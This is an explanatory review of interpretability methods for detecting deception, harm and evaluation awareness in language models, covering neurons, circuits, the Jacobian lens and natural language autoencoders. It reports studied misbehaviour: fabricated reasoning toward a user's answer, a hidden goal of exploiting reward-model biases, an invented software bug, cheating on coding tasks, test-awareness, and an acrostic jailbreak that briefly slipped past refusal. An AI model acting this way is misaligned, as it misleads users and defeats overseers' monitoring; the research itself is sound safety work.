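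When a model says the Moon landing was staged, its active neurons might include ones that represent the Moon, film studios, the year 1969 and agreement. Even if we could interpret every active neuron, we might not know whether the model was lying to please the user or was simply wrong, because the same neurons could be active in both cases. Whether the answer is a lie depends on how the model combined its information about the landing and about the user to produce it. Shone and Dunlap found that even for ordinary facts, making a model answer wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata accepts that we don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

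A single neuron may track something close to deception or harm. The nearest test so far is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which used neurons to detect harmful text. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words their outputs promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

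The neurons did better than a keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than a fixed vocabulary. Trained classifiers did better still, which suggests that some of the relevant information is spread over other neurons, although the selection may also have missed the best ones. Autoencoder features performed similarly against simple probes. But using neurons doesn't require training a second network, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or deal with differences between training runs.

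Neurons with written descriptions also have an advantage when labeled examples are scarce, such as examples of a model's own lies, because researchers can look for a neuron whose description mentions deceit. But without enough labeled examples, they can't measure how often that neuron's activation correctly indicates a lie.

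## How far do circuits explain abstract reasoning?

A model that says the Moon landing was staged may be trying to please the user, or it may have the facts wrong. A researcher would have to trace how the model arrived at its answer to tell which. Circuit analysis tries to do this by identifying the components that carry out a task and what each one passes to the others. The most thorough early example involves no abstract concept, but it shows how much work it takes to establish a convincing circuit.

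### Who gets the drink?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They generated the prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, and filled in names, places and objects from short lists of one-token words.

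Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score for the wrong name, "John", from the score for the right name, "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reused the task, explains its appeal. The answer is a single token, so it is easy to score, and the researcher controls everything that varies in the template. The researcher can also change the names without changing any other word, which the main method requires.

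That method is activation patching. It needs a partner sentence with the same grammar but no right answer, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The researcher then follows three steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the Mary-and-John sentence again, but replace one head's output with the output saved from the partner sentence.
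3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure D again.

If D drops sharply, the head was supplying information that favoured "Mary". But the drop doesn't show whether the head affected the answer directly or through later heads. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues developed a variant called path patching, which holds the other heads at their original values so that the changed output can reach only one chosen destination. They first found the heads that directly affect the final scores, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names.

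### Twenty-six heads

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that copy to detect the repetition |
| Subject inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", turn later heads away from "John" |
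| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues used more than attention maps to assign these roles. To test whether the name movers copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

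The researchers also worked out what information the subject-inhibition heads pass on, which could be the repeated name itself ("John") or the position where it first appeared. They wrote sentences in which one or both of these were wrong, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the model's run on the original sentence.

| | Position correct | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name correct | D = 3.55 | D = −0.99 |
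| Name random | D = 2.45 | D = −1.96 |
| Name reversed | D = 1.77 | D = −3.16 |

A simple sum comes close to all six results:

D ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n

where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or reversed name. With both reversed, for instance, it predicts −3.30. So the heads carry both kinds of information, but position matters more. No account of how a model handles an abstract concept is anywhere near this precise.

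Wang and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output on partner sentences. D fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value. However, they left all the feed-forward layers running. Removing any one of these after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only what the attention heads do, and it depends on feed-forward processing that nobody had explained.

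Removing all three name movers reduced D by surprisingly little, only 5%, because backup heads took over. An experimenter relying on removal alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found groups for which the gap in D reached 3.09. The circuit can therefore reproduce most of the model's normal behaviour while missing much of its backup mechanism. A circuit with half as many heads came closer to the full model's D, so a good recovery score does not identify a unique circuit.

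### A name for the circuit

What people usually call the indirect-object circuit finds the names in a sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. None of these steps needs to represent giving or receiving. In the templates used to study the circuit, the indirect object is always the name that appears once, so picking that name gives the same answers as identifying the indirect object.

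To separate them, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these passages, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead of Mary did not raise the error rate, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

The prediction was good and supports the more modest description. But more than three-quarters of the time, the model ranked the right name higher, and counting repetitions can't explain that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand what happens in these passages.

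### Building a graph from features

An attention head may do many unrelated things across different texts, so a circuit made of heads is hard to relate to concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from learned features instead. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers, because they needed features that reproduce the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its activations. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

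Putting this network in place of the feed-forward layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers used only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.)

The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjusted it for each prompt. They kept the attention weights that the original model computed and added error terms to make up for whatever the features missed. The adjusted version gives exactly the same output as the original because it was built to, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

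The resulting attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. Adding up the edges into a feature gives its total input. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with invented numbers. A feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 3.5. The graph then predicts that halving the "Texas" feature will reduce this input by 1.0.

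Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all possible paths and discards the least influential nodes. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic methods, but none grouped the features well enough. The warning from Pafla and colleagues about categories that come from the researcher therefore applies most directly to this step.

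### Checking the graph against the model

A graph is only a hypothesis, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

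Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first feature's influence on the second in the graph and the actual effect on the second of removing the first. The graph's predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the removed feature but much worse many layers after it.

Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Their method also holds activations fixed up to the end of that range, so some changes within it match the graph automatically. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

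Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research.

### From a harmful request to a refusal

Harm is a higher-order concept, since a request can be harmful without containing any particular word. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb. They traced the graph back from the token "I" because the model's refusals very often begin with it.

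The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and other weapons. These features and the word "make" activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those features, together with features for a conversation between a person and an assistant, activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to output "I".

In one test, the user disguised the request by hiding the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. According to the graph, it had produced the letters through separate paths without combining them into the concept of a bomb. Once it had written the word, features for bombs became active, but features for making bombs did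 not.

The researchers then activated one of the "make a bomb" features at that point, at ten times its later strength, and the model could refuse immediately. More general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most and never made it the most likely response. This is good evidence that refusal depends on recognising what the user is asking for, not just the topic. A probe for "bomb" could have detected the topic without showing that the model had not yet recognised the request.

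The graph was less helpful in explaining why the refusal came at the start of a new sentence. Features for the start of a sentence seemed to be involved. When the researchers turned them off and kept the attention weights fixed, the model mostly refused without first writing "However". When they let the attention weights change, the model kept complying. So an important part of the mechanism was in the attention heads, which the graph does not explain.

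Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Some respond to particular dangers, such as software backdoors, in ordinary text, and feed into others that respond to many kinds of harmful requests in conversations. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model first learns about separate kinds of harm, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general feature for harmful requests.

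These features can be read, affect behaviour and apply to many kinds of request, but it is less clear that they represent harm. A feature for "requests that Anthropic trained the model to refuse" would be active on nearly the same prompts. Testing harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses would help to separate the two. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, provides another useful case. When a user suggested that they would do something harmful with the answer to a multiple-choice question, the model picked a wrong option instead of the right one it would otherwise have chosen. If the same features caused both the wrong answer and ordinary refusals, they would do more than trigger an apology.

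### Working backwards from the user's answer

Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples comes closer to the problem of the Moon landing. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, and told it that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote its reasoning as though it had done the calculation, and gave the cosine as 0.8.

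In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4. The next step of the problem was to multiply by 5, so the model had divided 4 by 5 to find the number that would produce the user's answer. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the model's conclusion changed to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 64, which the model could work out, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

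Circuits add to the evidence from probes and neurons because they can sometimes show that an answer came from what the user said and not from the calculation the model described. They don't show that the model meant to mislead anyone. The graph also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

The ground truth was firmer for a model that a separate team had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they were presented without the conversation format. One bias was a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability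 of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

Here the researchers could trace behaviour to a goal they knew was there. But they could recognise the main feature because the model's training data included documents describing the biases, and the feature responded to those documents. Researchers wouldn't have that clue for a goal that nobody had written about.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. A graph with no sign of deception would therefore be weak evidence that an answer was honest.

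Error terms are one reason for the failures. Nobody can interpret them, and they have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. A safety monitor would be most useful on unusual text like this.

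The graphs also do not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". The graph for the multiple-choice question about the Second World War had the same gap, which Kamath and colleagues later partly filled. The GPT-2 circuit has the opposite limitation, since it explains attention but not the feed-forward layers.

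The graphs also show only active features. Claude seems to have "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher needs to know what turned these features off, but inactive features don't appear in the graph unless someone thinks to add them. A lie could involve suppressing the honest answer in a similar way.

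Feature labels are unreliable even for arithmetic. While studying 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could run every two-digit addition problem. Researchers can't check a feature for harmful requests this way, because they can't list every harmful request.

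Finally, each graph explains one output token. This was enough to find planning in a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the last word of the poem only when the change was made at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied.

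Deception may be spread across many tokens. Suppose a model selling a used car describes its good points, changes the subject when the customer asks about the brakes and later offers a discount for a quick decision. These moves mislead the customer together, so no single token contains the lie. A reply of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs, and Anthropic says its method takes a few hours of work even on short prompts. AI agents could now do much of the labelling, but someone would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

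### Do circuits survive rewording?

The evidence that circuits explain abstract reasoning is uneven. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with "Mary" when "John" has already appeared twice. They took the subject-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings and patched them into the originals. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in logits, barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, because the heads depend on the distance between the two mentions of "John" and not on where the sentence starts. Patching in outputs from sentences that repeated "Mary" instead reduced this preference far more.

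Ordinary rewording also moves words around, which complicates automatic methods for finding circuits. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing methods assumed a circuit is the same at every token position. But in the Mary-and-John circuit, a head's role depends on whether it is operating at the second "John" or at the final "to".

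Two prompts with the same meaning could also produce circuit graphs with different features, even if the model handled them in much the same way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. Grouping the features by hand might reveal what the graphs have in common, but the researcher's choice of groups would then partly determine how stable the circuit looks.

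Refusal is the most encouraging case, because several dozen features recurred across 200 different requests. This shows that parts of the mechanism are shared, but not that one circuit produces all the refusals. Antonyms are a reason for caution, because Opiełka and colleagues found that the attention heads that contributed most to the answer changed with the format of the question.

### Circuits made of neurons

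Circuits don't have to be built from a transcoder's features. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness:

F(C) = (D(C) − D(∅)) / (D(M) − D(∅))

Here D is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit set to its average activation. A perfect circuit scores 1, and everything outside it scores 0.

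About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than features, mainly because researchers had used the feed-forward layer's output instead of its hidden units. Correcting this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each unit's effect removed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

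Neurons also have a practical advantage, because they are the model's own parts and leave no error terms. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons. The result from Arora and colleagues is compatible with this, because they measured how many units a circuit needs.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. Finding the same intermediate step in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that the transcoder created that step.

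Researchers often can't write a matched partner for each sentence, so Arora and colleagues also searched for circuits without using pairs. Neurons still did as well as features. But the sentences came from the same four templates and the answer was still a choice between two verb forms, so the experiment didn't test ordinary text. Their method also keeps the attention weights fixed, so, like attribution graphs, it doesn't explain how the model computes those weights.

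### An agent on live websites

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried several standard interpretability methods on a realistic error. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

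The researchers looked for attention heads and feed-forward layers responsible for these errors. Their best intervention strengthened all the heads in layer 22 and weakened three feed-forward layers. It corrected 8.9% of the errors but made 2.4% of the valid actions invalid. Interfering with single components could produce invalid actions, but these were often gibberish, unlike the plausible mistakes the model made without intervention.

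Patching was difficult because the researchers could not make well-matched pairs of runs. A valid action and an invalid one usually came from different pages, tasks and histories. When the researchers removed the model's chosen action from the list, the model produced an invalid action only 38% of the time, and the two runs were no longer comparable after that step. Patching showed that the list of actions mattered, but not which part of it. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

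A linear probe did better, predicting errors before the model had written anything, with a ranking score of 0.80. Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON. The direction was therefore partly tied to the format, and it did not explain how the model had chosen an action.

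Aghzal and colleagues studied one small model and did not try attribution graphs, so a circuit that their methods could not find may still cause these errors. Their study does show how much the GPT-2 result depended on matched sentences and words in predictable places. Anyone could also check whether an action was on the list, an advantage that a study of deception would lack.

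## Can activations be translated into words?

Probes, features and circuits all require someone to name the concept. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that output words. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of single tokens, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few short paragraphs. Either can produce words such as "fraud" or "suspicious" without anyone asking about fraud, but researchers still have to show that the words accurately describe the activation.

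### From an activation to a list of words

An older method, the logit lens, also gets words out of a middle layer. It applies U, the fixed matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, directly to that layer's residual stream, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of a model and badly before that, because the way information is represented changes across layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, tried it on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layer 15 and just above, the top tokens were words like "been", "not" and "a", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

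Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, allow for the layers in between. Let hₗ(t) be the activation at layer l and position t, and z(t′) the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. They compute how a small change in the first would change the second, and average the result:

Jₗ = E[∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)], with t′ ≥ t

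The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 samples of ordinary text. Jₗ is a square table of numbers, one table per layer, and it stands in for everything the later layers do. The readout for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jₗh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. Sorting the results gives the list of words.

Averaging matters because an activation's effect in a single prompt combines its general effect on what the model is likely to say with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small push along a "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of 1,000 texts. In the 10 texts about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 2.0. In any one of those 10, the direction would seem to mean "eight". Averaged over all 1,000, the push raises "spider" by 0.3 and "eight" by only 0.02. In the researchers'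 tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaging over as few as ten texts beat the logit lens.

On the Gemma prompt, the new lens ranked "Spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, earlier than the word appeared with the logit lens. In later layers, the top words were "legs" and "claws".

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer, so researchers can swap two concepts and leave the rest of the activation alone. If an activation extends 3 units along "spider" and 0.2 along "ant", and the two directions are perpendicular, the swap changes it to 0.2 along "spider" and 3 along "ant". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped these concepts while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

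They repeated the test on 50 prompts that each require an unstated middle step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to have used "spider" before it had worked out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contained a little of "eight" and the swap changed the answer directly.

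One swap can also change several answers. Replacing "France" with "China" gave "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan" in answer to four questions, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, they succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers. This is strong evidence that the directions for countries are general, but there is no such evidence for small numbers, which the model may represent in some other way.

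In another experiment, the researchers computed an ordinary probe direction for each middle step from average activations and split it into two parts. The first was the best approximation of the probe direction they could build from 25 of the lens's token directions, and it accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the model's answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when they also held the relevant token directions fixed. So most of a successful probe's direction may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

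### What a list of words leaves out

A concept can affect the output without going through the lens's directions. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, past-tense sentences strongly activated a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. The absence of "lie" or "trick" from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model is being honest. The researchers accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not show up at all.

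In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether this is because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens can't read what they contain. Some lists from later layers make no sense either.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word would occur. This version handles long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes shows the answer without the middle step.

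The most serious limit for abstract concepts is that a list doesn't show how its words fit together. "Fake" was near the top in four of the paper's examples:

| Situation | What "fake" seems to refer to |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads the emails in a staged blackmail scenario | The scenario |
| Opus 4.5 reads search results that a tester has invented | The search results |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug and decides to invent one | The bug |
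| A model trained to cheat on coding tasks gets an ordinary coding request | Its own intended answer, on the researchers' reading |

In the first two cases the model has detected someone else's deception, and in the last two it may be about to deceive someone itself. The researchers could tell the two kinds of case apart only by reading the transcripts. A monitor that raised an alarm at "fake" would do so in both.

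The paper also makes the larger claim that these directions work like the "global workspace" some neuroscientists use to explain which thoughts people can report. Erik Hoel's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, criticizes the method as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Hoel also notes that open models show no clear division into the three bands of layers the paper describes, as axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports. But the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. The swaps are good evidence whether or not the comparison with the brain is correct.

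### A round trip through English

The other method can express how concepts relate, because it writes sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it. The activation h goes into the gap as though it were a word, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, without seeing h, and produces an estimate of h. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

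L = E|h − R(V(h))|²

Here V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E|h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, an error of 0.1 scores 0.8.

In the first stage of training, called the warm-start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one stops. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that let the reconstructor closely approximate h, and the score rises to between 0.6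 and 0.8.

The loss does not require an explanation to be true, or even readable. Some early runs without the warm-start drifted into garbled text while the score went up. The text stayed readable once the warm-start was added, and paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is fairly good evidence that the two copies are not using a private code. But the warm-start also teaches the verbalizer one model's guesses about what goes on in another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Pafla and colleagues' worry about categories that come from outside the model applies here too.

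### Right theme, wrong detail

The explanations often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation described the text as citing the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not mention. For a couplet about a rabbit, another quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were related to the text. Claims repeated at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true.

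*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective permits such errors because it tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. A villager can direct a visitor to "the captain's house" even if the man who lives there never went to sea. Similarly, "cites the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" may help the reconstructor find the right region of activations, whether or not the input text cites it.

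The reconstruction score can also fail to reward a better explanation, because two explanations can fit different sets of activations and still earn the same reward (Chen, 2026, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*). Suppose an activation is a single number. One explanation fits −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 half the time, and −1.41 and 1.41 a quarter of the time each. In both cases the best single guess is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training can't favour the correct explanation. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation.

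Chen found that unsupported details increase under the standard training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Both findings may be right, since they studied different models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some tests it could fall if training went on for long.

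A good score for a whole explanation therefore doesn't show that any particular sentence in it is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users nevertheless rely mainly on that score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting one claim at a time. On average, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

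Claims about the input can be checked against the input itself, but claims about what the model was doing with it are harder to check. The most convincing check used the model's training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned drinking vodka late at night, and the explanations described the writer as Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples. The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

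The Jacobian lens found no Russian-related words at those early positions. Either the lens missed something Russian-related there, or the explanations added it. The faulty training data makes the first possibility more plausible, but it doesn't show what the activations at those positions contained.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test what the edit does. Opus 4.6 normally ends the "grab it" couplet from the circuit research with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited explanations and steered the model with the difference between them.

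This worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. It then gave odd numbers much more often. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the rule. The original behaviour is fragile, though, and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

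### Does the model suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. It is a higher-order concept because no fixed wording marks a test, and whether a prompt is one depends on who sent it and why. Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it suspects a test. In one transcript of the blackmail scenario it didn't, but an explanation of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

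To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of the model's responses. Another model read the explanations, and a transcript counted as aware if it judged that any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model being evaluated never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

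Because one position in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware, the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If explanations wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 times, and mistakes at different positions were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The researchers estimated the noise level from 50 coding sessions, of which the measure flagged two (4%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Noise could easily explain a figure just above 5%, but it is unlikely to explain the 26% for SWE-bench.

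Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say plainly that nobody can observe the model's underlying belief. They therefore checked whether the measure moved as the belief should under three manipulations:

- Most evaluations scored higher than real use.
- Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered the measure on all six evaluations they tried.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic never raised it, though several of the decreases were within the noise.

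A measure unrelated to testing would probably have failed these checks, but a measure of how much a text looks like a test would have passed. Evaluations look more like tests than real conversations do, and rewriting them to be more realistic removes the signs. The steering direction came from comparing a prompt that included a statement that the model was being tested with one that didn't, so adding it could put the idea of testing into the explanations regardless of what the model believed. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so at least twice the measure has treated testing as a topic of conversation as if it were the model's suspicion of being tested.

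Some cases would separate the two possibilities. A student who pastes in an old exam question gives the model text that looks like a test, although nobody is testing the model. A user who announces a safety exercise and then sends a casual message is testing the model with text that doesn't look like a test.

In the blackmail scenario, the model often said that it suspected a test, which provides something close to ground truth. The measure did worse there, showing less awareness than the model had expressed. One reason is that 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test.

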